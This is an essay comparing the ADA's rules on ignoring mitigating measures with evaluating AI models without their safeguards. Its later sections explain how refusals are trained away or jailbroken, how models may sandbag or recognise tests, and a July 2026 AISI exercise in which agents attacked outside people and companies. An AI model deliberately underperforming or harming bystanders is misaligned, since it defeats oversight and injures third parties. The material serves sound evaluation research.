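In its 2009 proposal to amend the Code of Federal Regulations, the EEOC also estimated the cost of the wider definition, using an upper limit of one million workers who might consider themselves newly covered. In surveys, the average cost of an accommodation ranged from $462 to $1,434, and the share of disabled workers who ask for one ranged from 16% to 82%. Spread over five years, the cost comes to between about $15 million and $235 million a year for all employers, though the EEOC thought the figure would very likely be under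 $100 million. The range is wide because the data were poor, but even the highest figure is small for a whole economy, which supports Stevens's view that covering too many people does limited harm.

### Surgery that removes an impairment

Surgery is harder to classify than medication because it can end an impairment, while medication usually only controls its effects. The EEOC's 2009 draft listed surgical interventions as mitigating measures, "except for those that permanently eliminate an impairment". Under that wording, a court would have ignored the benefit of an operation that only relieved an impairment, but would have considered the benefit of one that permanently cured it.

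Many people who commented on the draft asked the EEOC to leave out surgery altogether. Others wanted to remove the exception for permanent cures, or to extend it to operations that "substantially correct" an impairment. Some liked the wording but asked for examples. The EEOC dropped the whole phrase about surgery from the final rule because the comments showed confusion about how it would apply, and left courts to consider surgery case by case.

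The EEOC did not decide whether the benefits of a permanent cure should count. The distinction in the draft still makes sense under the statute. If an operation has removed the impairment entirely, no condition remains for a court to imagine untreated, and the patient would have to rely on a record of disability or on how the employer regarded them. Partial or uncertain cures are harder to classify. A replacement hip may restore normal walking for many years and then wear out, and a transplanted kidney works only as long as the patient takes drugs to prevent rejection. In both cases, it is unclear whether the surgery eliminated the impairment or is controlling it.

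### One worker, three questions

Hoyer and Sensenbrenner wrote that the rule on corrective measures was meant to end a "catch-22" in which employers rejected people because of a condition and courts then found them too healthy to sue. Congress told courts to ignore treatment only when deciding whether the law covers someone, because an employer has to deal with the worker's condition as treated. Orr, a pharmacist, had to eat soon after each insulin injection and lost his job for closing a one-pharmacist store at lunchtime. Under the 2008 rule, a court would ignore the insulin when deciding whether someone in his position was covered, but could consider it when deciding whether he needed a lunch break.

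To decide whether the ADA covers the pharmacist, a court would now consider how the diabetes would affect the pharmacist without insulin. The 2008 Act added bodily functions to the list of major life activities, including those of the endocrine system, which controls blood sugar through hormones such as insulin. Under the EEOC's regulations, diabetes will virtually always count as substantially limiting, so the court should be able to decide this quickly. The pharmacist would not need to show that diabetes interferes with eating or working, or to describe the burden of injections and blood tests.

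In deciding on accommodation, the court considers the pharmacist as he is, on insulin. The insulin keeps him well enough to work, but he has to eat on time because insulin without food can push his blood sugar dangerously low. The EEOC lists breaks for insulin and blood-sugar checks as an example of an accommodation that a person may need because of treatment. Closing for half an hour at lunch is a similar request, which the store could refuse only by showing significant difficulty or expense. If a different treatment had no bad effects and removed the need for breaks, the store would not have to accommodate him.

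The store might also argue that he is a direct threat, since a pharmacist with low blood sugar could collapse or give a customer the wrong drug. His insulin counts here too, both for the control it gives him and for the risk it brings. Before rejecting someone on this ground, the employer must ask whether an accommodation would remove the risk or reduce it to an acceptable level, according to the EEOC guidance reproduced in Corada's *Appendix to 29 CFR Part 1630*. In Orr's case, the appeals court had suggested that working without a proper meal break might make him a danger to himself, which under the current rules would be a reason to give him the break.

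If the pharmacist instead stopped taking insulin, he would still have a disability, and the store could not order him to resume treatment. But it could assess him in his untreated condition, and would probably have good grounds to find him unable to do the job safely.

The main advantage of this arrangement is that the pharmacist can give the same account of his health throughout. He can say that his diabetes would be disabling without insulin and is well controlled with it, and neither statement weakens the other. Gary Branham, who had to convince a court that he was both ill enough to sue and well enough to be a criminal investigator, would have had a much easier case.

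### Proving the uncorrected state

A court that ignores treatment has to estimate how limited the person would be without it, and O'Connor had warned that this would lead to guesswork. The EEOC suggests using evidence of what the person could do before treatment, the expected course of the condition if untreated, or other reliable information. Someone who started blood-pressure medication early and never experienced any limitation can still have a disability if they would now be limited without the drug. The EEOC expected that courts would often need no such evidence, which is realistic for the conditions on its list, including epilepsy, cancer and diabetes.

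For other conditions, people have lost because they did not supply the evidence. The National Council on Disability, an independent federal agency, describes several early cases in *A Promising Start* (2013). In *Lloyd v. Housing Authority*, a maintenance mechanic had asthma and high blood pressure. The court accepted that it had to consider him untreated, but he had offered no evidence of how either condition would affect him without treatment. Without such evidence, the judge wrote, courts would have to "gaze into a crystal ball" and "put on a white coat". The mechanic did persuade the court that he was substantially limited in working after a transfer to another site, apparently based on his condition with treatment. In another case, a man who took medication for several mental health conditions had not identified which activities they limited, "whether treated or untreated". The court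 dismissed his claim but let him rewrite it.

Two people with better evidence were more successful. A senior lawyer at a state commission used a breathing machine for sleep apnoea, and his employer argued that the machine had cured him. The court disregarded the machine's effect and let the claim proceed because he had described how the untreated condition affected his sleep and concentration. Another man used pain medication and a cane or crutches for a permanent knee injury. Two doctors had stated that he should never squat, kneel, run, jump or use stairs. The judge called it "problematic" to imagine him without his coping methods, but found the medical evidence sufficient at that stage of the case.

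O'Connor was therefore right that the rule would create a problem of proof, but the problem looks manageable. The record in Murphy's case already included his untreated blood pressure, and a doctor could have described what usually happens when someone with asthma like the mechanic's stops treatment. The burden falls mainly on people whose condition is not on the EEOC's list and whose lawyer, if they have one, doesn't think to ask a doctor what would happen without treatment.

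### What happened in court

Before the 2008 Act, employers won well over 90% of cases under Title I, according to Sharona Hoffman (2008). That figure includes wins on every ground, so it doesn't measure how many people lost because of the definition of disability. But the definition was clearly a large part of the problem. The Great Lakes ADA Center lists epilepsy, multiple sclerosis, HIV and cancer among the conditions that courts commonly found not to be disabilities, often without asking whether discrimination had occurred.

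The National Council on Disability found 810 federal district court decisions that mentioned the 2008 Act and analysed more than 200 of them in depth. The Act applied to 78% of these, and about a fifth of the cases it applied to ended on procedural grounds, such as a missed deadline. In the rest, plaintiffs succeeded in showing a disability more than three-quarters of the time. They also succeeded on that point in six of the seven federal appeals court cases that had applied the Act. Success often meant only that a judge had refused to dismiss the claim at an early stage.

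Even so, almost six in ten plaintiffs in the district court decisions lost the proceeding. Of those who succeeded on the disability question, about 55% either won or could continue with their case. These figures imply that out of every 100 plaintiffs, at most 25 failed on the disability question, while about 34 succeeded on it but lost on another issue.

The Council called plaintiffs' new success rate on the question of disability "dramatically better", comparing it with earlier studies in which courts threw out more than 90% of claims. The older figure covers whole cases, so the two aren't directly comparable. The share of plaintiffs in the newer cases who lost the proceeding, nearly 60%, is a fairer comparison. It still suggests a big improvement, though many of the other plaintiffs had only reached the next stage.

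*An Empirical Analysis of Case Outcomes Under the ADA Amendments Act* (Befort 2013) makes a better comparison. The Act is not retroactive, so for several years courts decided some cases under the old definition of disability and others under the new one. Befort collected every reported federal summary judgment decision under Title I from January 2010 to April 2013. In a summary judgment, a judge decides a claim without a trial because the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to settle. Because both groups of cases come from the same forty months, a general change in judges' attitudes is less likely to explain the difference in outcomes.

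Employers won a significantly smaller share of these rulings on the ground that the worker had no disability. Courts ruled more often on whether the worker was qualified for the job, and were more likely to find that the worker was not. Workers gained more on disability than they lost on qualification. This is good evidence that part of the dispute moved from coverage to qualification, as Congress had wanted, but also that some workers who would once have lost on coverage now lose on qualification.

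Befort thinks judges are still uneasy about disability claims, especially requests for accommodation. This view has some support. Under the old rule, the people who established coverage were those who remained quite ill despite treatment, and many of them were probably unqualified for the job. The Act extended coverage to healthier people, so one might have expected a smaller share to lose on qualification. Another possible explanation is that employers put more effort into arguing about qualification now that they can no longer win on coverage. The outcomes alone don't show which explanation is right.

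In *McElwee v. County of Orange*, an appeals court made this move explicitly. A man with an autism spectrum disorder had volunteered at a county nursing home for about 13 years when it dismissed him for following female staff, staring at them and making inappropriate remarks. The trial court ruled that he had no disability. The appeals court strongly hinted that this was wrong under the new Act, but chose not to decide the point. It assumed that he had a disability and ruled against him because his behaviour made him unqualified and the accommodations he wanted were unreasonable.

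Later research is more mixed. Barbara Hoffman compared cases brought by cancer survivors before and after the Act and found that it had become significantly easier for them to prove a disability. In an article on decisions up to the end of 2013, Porter concluded that courts were following Congress's instruction to read the definition broadly. But *Explaining "Not Disabled" Cases Ten Years After the ADAAA* (Porter 2019) covers 976 decisions about the definition from 2014 to 2018, and Porter judged that courts wrongly found no disability in 210 of them, more than one in five. Another lawyer might classify some of these cases differently, but 210 is too many to explain by a few disagreements.

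Porter classified only eight of the 210 as courts that wrongly counted mitigating measures. One court found that a man's depression was not a disability because medication had allegedly relieved it. Another cited *Kirkingburg* in holding that it had to consider how a man with sight in one eye had learned to compensate. *Still Kickin’ After All These Years* (Widiss 2015) calls overridden decisions like *Sutton* "shadow precedents" because courts sometimes continue to rely on them. Porter put courts that seemed unaware of the 2008 Act in a separate group, so more than eight may have made errors about treatment. Even so, most courts seem to have had little trouble with an instruction this direct.

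More often, plaintiffs failed to use the provision on bodily functions that Congress had given them. In 34 of the 210 cases, the plaintiff never mentioned bodily functions, although showing that one was limited was often the easiest way to prove a disability. One plaintiff with diabetes did not argue that it limited her endocrine system, and she lost.

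## Which parts of an AI system are safeguards

When Congress told courts to ignore mitigating measures, it gave them a list of examples. An evaluator who wants to rate a model without its safeguards needs a similar list. Filters and access limits clearly belong on it, but other cases are harder. If a developer keeps virology papers out of the training data and the model never learns virology, it is unclear whether the missing knowledge is a safeguard to ignore or a fact about the model.

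### The layers of a deployed system

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, sorts protective measures by whether they act on the model's knowledge, its behaviour, the text going into and out of it, or people's access to it. Developers usually combine several of these measures.

The earliest layer is data filtering. A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Before pretraining, the developer can use keyword lists or small classifiers to find and delete documents on a dangerous subject. The Forum warns that these documents may also contain useful medical knowledge, and that a model may still work out something dangerous by combining harmless pieces of information.

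A developer can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. One way is to train the model a little more to scramble its internal processing of the dangerous subject while keeping its handling of other subjects the same.

Refusal training also takes place after pretraining. The developer shows the model examples of good refusals, or rewards it for answers that human or AI raters prefer. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, along with everything else it has learned. According to the Forum, current methods change surface behaviour without altering the underlying capabilities, and a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo the change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes such training as a "wrapper" around abilities the model already has.

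Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, which were separate AI systems that screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. When the classifiers detected one, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and Anthropic told the user about the switch. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but someone testing Fable 5's hacking skills through the public service would often have been scoring Opus 4.8's answers.

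Monitoring is used to detect misuse over a longer period. Anthropic began storing all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that spread over many requests. The company also limited access to Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. It offered Mythos 5 only to a group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It also planned a programme for biology researchers that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

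### Three tests

Three questions help distinguish a safeguard from a property of the model. Can someone remove the measure without retraining the model? Does a copy of the weights include it? Does the model still have the ability that the measure blocks?

Anthropic's classifiers are clearly safeguards. The company can turn them off without retraining anything, as it did for Mythos 5. A thief who copied the weights would not get the classifiers. Mythos 5 has the dangerous ability, so the classifiers don't remove it from the underlying model.

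| Layer | Removable without retraining? | Travels with the weights? | Ability remains underneath? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | No; someone has to teach the model the missing material | Yes | Mostly no, if the filter was thorough |
| Knowledge removed after training | Usually not, but a little retraining often restores it | Yes | Largely yes |
| Trained refusals | Partly; some prompts get round them, and researchers can suppress them by altering the model's internal activity | Yes | Yes |
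| Classifiers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Monitoring | Yes | No | Yes |
| Access limits | Yes | No | Yes |

For a capability rating, the most important question is whether the model still has the ability, since that is what a pre-mitigation evaluation is meant to detect. The other two questions help show who could make the ability usable again. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the classifier. The stolen model will still have its trained refusals, but they won't stop a thief who knows how to retrain it.

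Classifiers, monitoring and access limits are clearly safeguards. An evaluator should treat refusals and unlearning as safeguards too, because they leave the dangerous ability largely in place. They look more like properties of the model only because they are part of its weights. Running a bare copy of the weights is therefore not enough for a pre-mitigation evaluation, since the copy still includes the refusals.

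Filtering a model's training data is a safeguard in the broad sense, since it makes harm less likely, but an evaluator can't switch it off once the model is trained. Rating the model without the filter would mean training another model on the unfiltered data and rating that one.

Some designs are harder to classify. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small modules to a network and trained it to store much of what it learned about each sensitive subject in a separate module. Their test model, with 800 million parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The developer can switch off a module without retraining the model. The model then performs on that subject much like one trained on data with the subject filtered out, and is about as hard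 to reteach the subject with a limited amount of retraining.

Whether the ability remains depends on which copy the evaluator rates. Anyone who holds the complete file can switch the virology module back on, but a copy from which the developer has deleted the module lacks most of the virology knowledge. If a thief could get the complete file, the evaluator should rate that one.

### Refusing and not knowing

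A model that refuses to answer can look the same from the outside as one that doesn't know the answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, examined whether the two also look the same inside the model. They put together 213 sets of four closely matched questions. In each set, one question was unanswerable, for example because it was about an invented person, and one was unsafe to answer. The other two were harmless versions that a model should answer.

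The researchers gave these questions to six language models and recorded their internal activity. For each kind of refusal, they calculated the average difference in activity between the questions a model refused and the matching ones it answered. They then compared the directions of the two differences on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The highest score within each model was between 0.70 and 0.79. The two kinds of refusal differed more clearly in later layers, where one was linked to signals of uncertainty and the other to signals about safety and policy.

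The overlap was also stronger in one direction. A simple detector trained to spot safety refusals correctly classified 80% to 86% of the questions about missing knowledge. A detector trained on missing knowledge correctly classified only 58% to 63% of the safety questions, not much better than guessing. An evaluator who looks inside a model for signs of refusal could therefore easily mistake a lack of knowledge for a safety refusal.

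Models do not always indicate when they lack knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The filtered models often responded to health questions by repeating themselves or giving fluent but false answers.

Rathi and Radford then trained the filtered models to refuse medical questions. The most successful version refused them twice as often as a model that had seen all the medical text, but was not noticeably more likely to refuse ordinary requests. A model can therefore refuse requests that it lacks the ability to fulfill, so a refusal is not evidence that it has the ability. To find out, the evaluator has to remove the refusals and test what the model can do.

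### How durable is missing knowledge?

If filtering prevents an ability from forming, the ability should be harder to restore than one that a model has only learned to withhold. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, they removed documents that contained several terms from a list associated with biological weapons risk. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage.

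Researchers tested the models on biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge but are fairly harmless themselves. When they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no noticeable loss of general knowledge.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the removed subject by training them further on text about it. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Their resistance was more than ten times that of comparison models that had learned the material and then undergone a form of unlearning called circuit breaking. Circuit breaking also failed quickly when the researchers trained the models on unrelated, harmless text, while the filtered models' knowledge of the subject did not increase.

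This experiment did not compare filtering directly with refusal training, because none of the models had been through the usual training for chat assistants and so had no ordinary refusals to remove. The evidence that refusals are fragile comes from other research, including the finding that a few dozen examples can undo them. The gap is large enough that filtering very likely lasts longer than refusals, but the experiments differ in ways that make it hard to say by how much.

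Filtering's advantage over unlearning also depends on what the developer removes. When Rathi and Radford deleted whole documents, restoring their largest model's medical performance took 1.5 times as much text as restoring a model after unlearning. When they removed individual medical words and phrases instead, restoring it took 13 times as much.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining. After filtering out medical documents, they used some of them at regular intervals to make the model worse at predicting medical text. At about a billion parameters, the model then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about twenty times as much, but still only about 0.01% of the number of tokens used in pretraining.

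Missing knowledge can be cheap to restore. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data, then restored the lost performance by training on the missing sequences. This took at most about $80 of computing, even for their largest model, which has 3 billion parameters. They estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text.

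That condition may be the real obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the research collection they used and its related tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and that truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Someone who already has a large, reliable collection of it may also need the model's help less. Filtering therefore seems to protect best against people who lack both the knowledge and the data.

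Filtering also leaves the model able to use information that someone else supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily after reading a short scientific summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary, because the filter had removed facts but not the ability to read and reason. Models with circuit breaking did badly even with the summary, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied text.

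O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works well for precise scientific knowledge, which a model learns from relatively few documents. It seems to work less well against tendencies such as producing abusive text. In earlier studies, models that had seen less toxic text in training were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. If this pattern holds, filtering can lower a model's capability score but is a poor way to change its propensities.

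### Comparing the layers with the Act's list

Most layers of an AI system at least loosely resemble one of the four classes of mitigating measure in Title 42 of the U.S. Code.

Trained refusals are most like learned adaptations, such as Hallie Kirkingburg's way of judging depth with one eye. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 1630* (2011) also lists behavioural therapy as a mitigating measure, which is perhaps closer, since someone else guides the change. Refusals differ from Kirkingburg's adaptation in that people can remove or bypass them. A developer can make a helpful-only version of the model, without the refusals, and a user can get round them with a cleverly worded request.

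Classifiers resemble devices such as hearing aids in that they are separate from the thing they correct and easy to remove. But a hearing aid goes wherever its wearer goes, while a classifier stays on the developer's computers when someone copies the model's weights. A malicious user also wants the classifier to fail, whereas people who wear hearing aids usually want them to work.

Access limits are a little like accommodations, because other people put both in place around the person or system. But an accommodation helps the worker do the job, while an access limit restricts the people who want to use the model. Monitoring, which often works by catching misuse after it has begun, has no real counterpart on the Act's list.

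Unlearning resembles surgery, and the EEOC's draft rule distinguished operations that are permanent cures from those that are not. Most current unlearning is not a permanent cure, because a little retraining brings the knowledge back. The comparison is imperfect because an outsider can undo unlearning on purpose, which is rarely a worry after an operation.

An ability that a model lacks because its training data was filtered is more like an impairment that never arose. Under the EEOC guidance that Corada reproduces, a predisposition to an illness is not an impairment. If someone with a family history of diabetes never develops it, a court has no diabetes to imagine untreated. Similarly, a model that never learned virology has no hidden knowledge of it for an evaluator to uncover. But an outsider can deliberately teach the model virology, and researchers can estimate how much effort that would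 take. An evaluator therefore has good reason to ask how easily someone could add the missing ability, which no court asks about a healthy person.

Assistive technology fits the analogy least well. A screen reader gives a blind person access to text, so it is more like a search tool given to an AI model than like a safeguard. Hearing aids and artificial limbs are similar. These devices reduce a limitation by increasing what a person can do, while an AI safeguard reduces what a system will do or what a user can get from it.

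### Additions that raise capability

Some parts of an AI system make the model more capable rather than restraining it. Anthropic's earlier models needed scaffolding (also called a harness) with extra tools to play a Pokémon game that Fable 5 finished using only screenshots. A larger computing budget also raises capability by letting a model work longer on a task or make more attempts.

Like a classifier, a harness can be removed without retraining the model and isn't included with the weights. An evaluator who removed everything detachable would therefore remove both, and would probably underestimate the danger because the model can achieve less without the harness. A pre-mitigation evaluation should remove the classifier to expose the model's ability but keep the harness, as an attacker would.

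The same scaffolding can contain both capabilities and safeguards. Bowen and colleagues note that it may include a search engine, which adds capability, or a content filter, which adds safety. Suppose the scaffolding for a programming assistant gives the model a command line, a notebook and repeated attempts, but blocks any command that would contact an outside computer. The evaluator should keep the first three, remove the block, and run the whole test on an isolated network so that nothing escapes.

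A single part can also both add capability and act as a safeguard. A search tool that returns only approved websites adds capability compared with having no search, but restricts the model compared with an ordinary search engine. The sensible comparison is with whatever an attacker could use instead. Someone with the weights can connect the model to any search engine, so the restriction counts as a safeguard and the evaluator should test with open search. Even a user of the public service may be able to paste in text found elsewhere. For a model trained on filtered data, the choice between restricted and open search could decide the rating, since the models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions on the missing subject when given relevant text.

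Withholding a tool can also be a safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model on filtered data, keep the sensitive knowledge in a separate database, and let only trusted users connect the two. The database would raise the model's capability, and the rule about who may use it would be an access limit. A pre-mitigation evaluation should therefore include the database. A limit on computing, such as a cap of ten attempts per user, is a safeguard when the company enforces it on the public, but an evaluator who applies the same cap in a pre-mitigation test has not tried hard enough to elicit the ability.

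## Measuring a model without its safeguards

An evaluator who has decided which parts of a system count as safeguards still has to obtain the model without them and measure what it can do, and neither step is simple. In July 2026, two tests of this kind led AI agents to attack people and companies unconnected to the tests.

### Getting past the refusals

Classifiers are easy to remove, and some developers switch them off for trusted outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that assesses advanced models.

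Trained refusals take more work to remove. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made a helpful-only version of gpt-oss-120b before publishing the model's weights for anyone to download in 2025. The researchers gave a nearly finished copy extra reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero. They also checked that the model still did well on general benchmarks, such as a set of graduate-level science questions, because clumsy retraining can damage a model and make it look less capable than it is.

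When rival models refused, the researchers used methods that need no retraining. They tried jailbreaks, and they asked the same question repeatedly and threw away the refusals. But a jailbreak may distract the model from the question and lower the quality of its answer.

Sometimes an evaluator can leave a model's refusals in place and ask proxy questions, which test a skill that an attacker would need without mentioning anything harmful. For one such test, biologists with doctorates wrote out laboratory procedures that they had used and that were not available online. They introduced errors into the steps, described what went wrong as a result, and asked for the cause. The test has 52 procedures with three questions each. Someone making a biological weapon would have to solve problems like these, but honest laboratory workers have to solve them too, so a model has little reason to refuse.

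In the study, gpt-oss refused many questions on only one of the four main biology tests, the one that asked directly about the stages of creating a biological threat. It never refused on hacking tests, and OpenAI o3, a stronger model offered only as a service, refused 0.7% of the time. The researchers therefore used the public version of o3 for hacking and a helpful-only version for biology. Proxy questions are convenient, but a good score shows only that the model can help with one step. The evaluator still has to judge how much that step matters to someone attempting the whole task.

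### How refusals lower a score

Suppose a model faces 100 tasks, refuses 60 and solves 75% of the other 40. It scores 30, but it might score near 75 if it attempted all 100.

The "might" depends on how well the model would do on the tasks it refused. Let r be the share of tasks it refuses, p its success rate on the tasks it attempts, and q the success rate it would have on the refused ones. Then

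observed score = (1 − r)p

score with no refusals = (1 − r)p + rq.

Here r is 0.6 and p is 0.75, so the score without refusals is 0.30 + 0.60q. It reaches 75% only if q is also 75%, that is, if the refused tasks are no harder for the model than the others. If the model could solve only a quarter of them, it would score 45%. From the observed score, we can conclude only that the true score lies between 30% and 90%.

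One reason to expect a lower q is that developers train models to refuse the most dangerous requests, which may call for rarer knowledge. But a model may also refuse an easy question because of one alarming word. Correcting the score by arithmetic is therefore a poor substitute for removing the refusals and running the test again.

The correction is impossible when a model refuses every task, because there are no attempted tasks from which to estimate p. This happened on the biological threat test, where the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release scored zero and human experts scored roughly 20%. After the researchers removed the refusals and trained the model further in biology, it scored higher than the experts.

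### Raising the score to what an attacker could reach

A model that no longer refuses may still perform well below what a skilled user could get out of it. To close this gap, the evaluator first has to decide which attacker to imitate. Wallace and colleagues imagined one with technical expertise, a collection of relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Some limit like this is necessary because, with unlimited training, an evaluator would be teaching the model new abilities and could end up rating almost any model as dangerous.

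For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned and gave it biology questions from public and internal collections. Because early tests had shown that it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, they had o3 insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

Even with this training, gpt-oss was worse than human experts at finding such mistakes. It beat o3 by one point on one of the internal biology tests and scored lower on the rest. Most of its improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser.

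The researchers trained the model to hack using 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into practice software to find a hidden string called a flag. They kept a harder, professional set for the final test, and scores on it rose by less than the margin of error. On five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

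The two subjects differed because, on the hacking tests, there were no refusals to remove and the browser was little use. In 74% of attempts the model did not try to browse, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. It more often failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily in working with tools, so a little more training on hacking did not fix these habits. A model with less prior training might have gained more.

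A simple formula shows how much it helps to spend computing on extra attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A 5% chance of success on one attempt becomes a 40% chance of at least one success over ten attempts and 92% over fifty. If the chance on each attempt is zero, more attempts don't help. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

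Whether an evaluator should allow 367 attempts depends on the attack. Someone searching a downloaded program for flaws can fail hundreds of times in private, but someone breaking into a live system would probably be noticed much sooner. The attacker also needs to be able to tell which attempt worked, which is easy when the task is to find a flag and much harder when the model is giving advice about an experiment.

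Other ways of using more computing did little for gpt-oss. On the hacking challenges, the researchers had the model generate several possible next steps and choose the best. They also trained it on successful solutions from a stronger model. None of these methods added more than four percentage points. Taking the most common of many answers, which can correct random errors but can't supply facts the model never learned, brought no improvement on biology questions.

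### Why the result is a lower bound

Let s(m) be the model's score when an evaluator uses method m, meaning some combination of prompt, tools, budget and training. Let T be the methods the evaluator tried and M all the methods open to the attacker in question. Since T is part of M,

max of s(m) over T ≤ max of s(m) over M.

The best score an evaluator finds is therefore no higher than the best score the model could achieve. If the evaluator's score reaches a capability threshold, the model has the capability. A lower score could mean that the model lacks the capability or that the evaluator missed a method that would have shown it.

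Wallace and colleagues say they did not use scaffolding that divides a job among several copies of a model, although earlier research had found that it helps with hacking. They also used little specialist software and did not retrain gpt-oss on the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its training data.

OpenAI still had to decide whether to publish the weights. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the "High" threshold in biology or hacking even after this training. The scores alone don't establish that conclusion, which also assumes that untried methods would not have raised the model to the threshold. The assumption was reasonable, because the imagined attacker had OpenAI's own training methods and the model still mostly scored below o3,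 which OpenAI had placed under the threshold. But o3's rating also depends on how hard someone tried to elicit its abilities.

The inequality concerns true scores, but a measured score can be too high because the highest of several noisy results tends to be partly luck. The usual remedy is to choose the method using one set of tasks and report its score on another. For hacking, Wallace and colleagues used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training and used the professional challenges only for the final test.

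Cheating can also inflate a score, because a model with a browser may find a published solution and copy it. To prevent this, the researchers had o3 compile a list of websites with solutions to the hacking challenges and blocked every site on it.

A low result can also go out of date, even though the weights stay the same. In December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult simulated network AISI had built. Anyone who downloaded gpt-oss still has it, and could now use a stronger model to write scaffolding or training data for it. The success of these much newer models does not show that OpenAI rated gpt-oss wrongly in 2025, but a developer who publishes weights should leave a margin for methods that do not yet exist.

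### Models that fail on purpose

A model might also score badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might have learned, for example, that high scores on dangerous tasks lead to restrictions. Its score would still be a lower bound on its ability, but possibly far below it. Trying more prompts or allowing more attempts might not help, because the model could hold back every time.

Task-specific training is more promising. Reinforcement learning rewards success, so a model that occasionally succeeds learns to succeed more often, whatever caused its earlier failures. If it never succeeds, there is nothing to reward, and the evaluator has to train it on worked solutions instead. Wallace and colleagues tried both methods on the hacking challenges, and neither improved performance much. They were imitating an attacker, not looking for sandbagging, but their result is modest evidence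 that gpt-oss had little hidden ability.

A model can sandbag selectively only if it recognises a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such recognition in eight models as they put them through 100 simulated hacking challenges at AISI. The challenges actually tested alignment, meaning whether a model acts as intended and respects the limits of its task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers.

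Newer Anthropic models were more suspicious that they were being tested, and they also broke the rules less. The researchers could not tell whether these models were better behaved or had realised that someone was checking. This evidence is about conduct and does not show any model hiding an ability. But a capability test is usually easier to recognise than a hidden test of conduct, since it is often an obvious puzzle with a clear answer. Models are therefore unlikely to be kept from sandbagging for long by not knowing that they are being tested.

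### How much guesswork remains

In *Sutton*, Justice O'Connor objected that ignoring corrective measures leads to guesswork. That objection is much weaker for AI, because a developer can often make a version of the model without safeguards and test it while the public keeps using the version with them.

Evaluators still have to estimate how far the best score falls short of what an attacker could achieve, because the inequality doesn't give the size of that gap. When the safeguard is filtered training data, few evaluators can afford to train a large unfiltered model for comparison. But evaluators can at least start from measurements of the actual model.

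The AI test has a different disadvantage. Running an AI agent without its safeguards can hurt people who don't know about the test.

### AISI's July 2026 test

AISI ran a hacking exercise in July 2026 to compare a new simulated network with an older one. It tested seven models in 122 runs, and in each run an agent had to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, the institute gave the agents access to the open internet because a capable human attacker would have it. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers so that they would not block the behaviour it wanted to measure. Both choices were common practice at the time.

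In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both in one of that model's 35 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five, included such actions.

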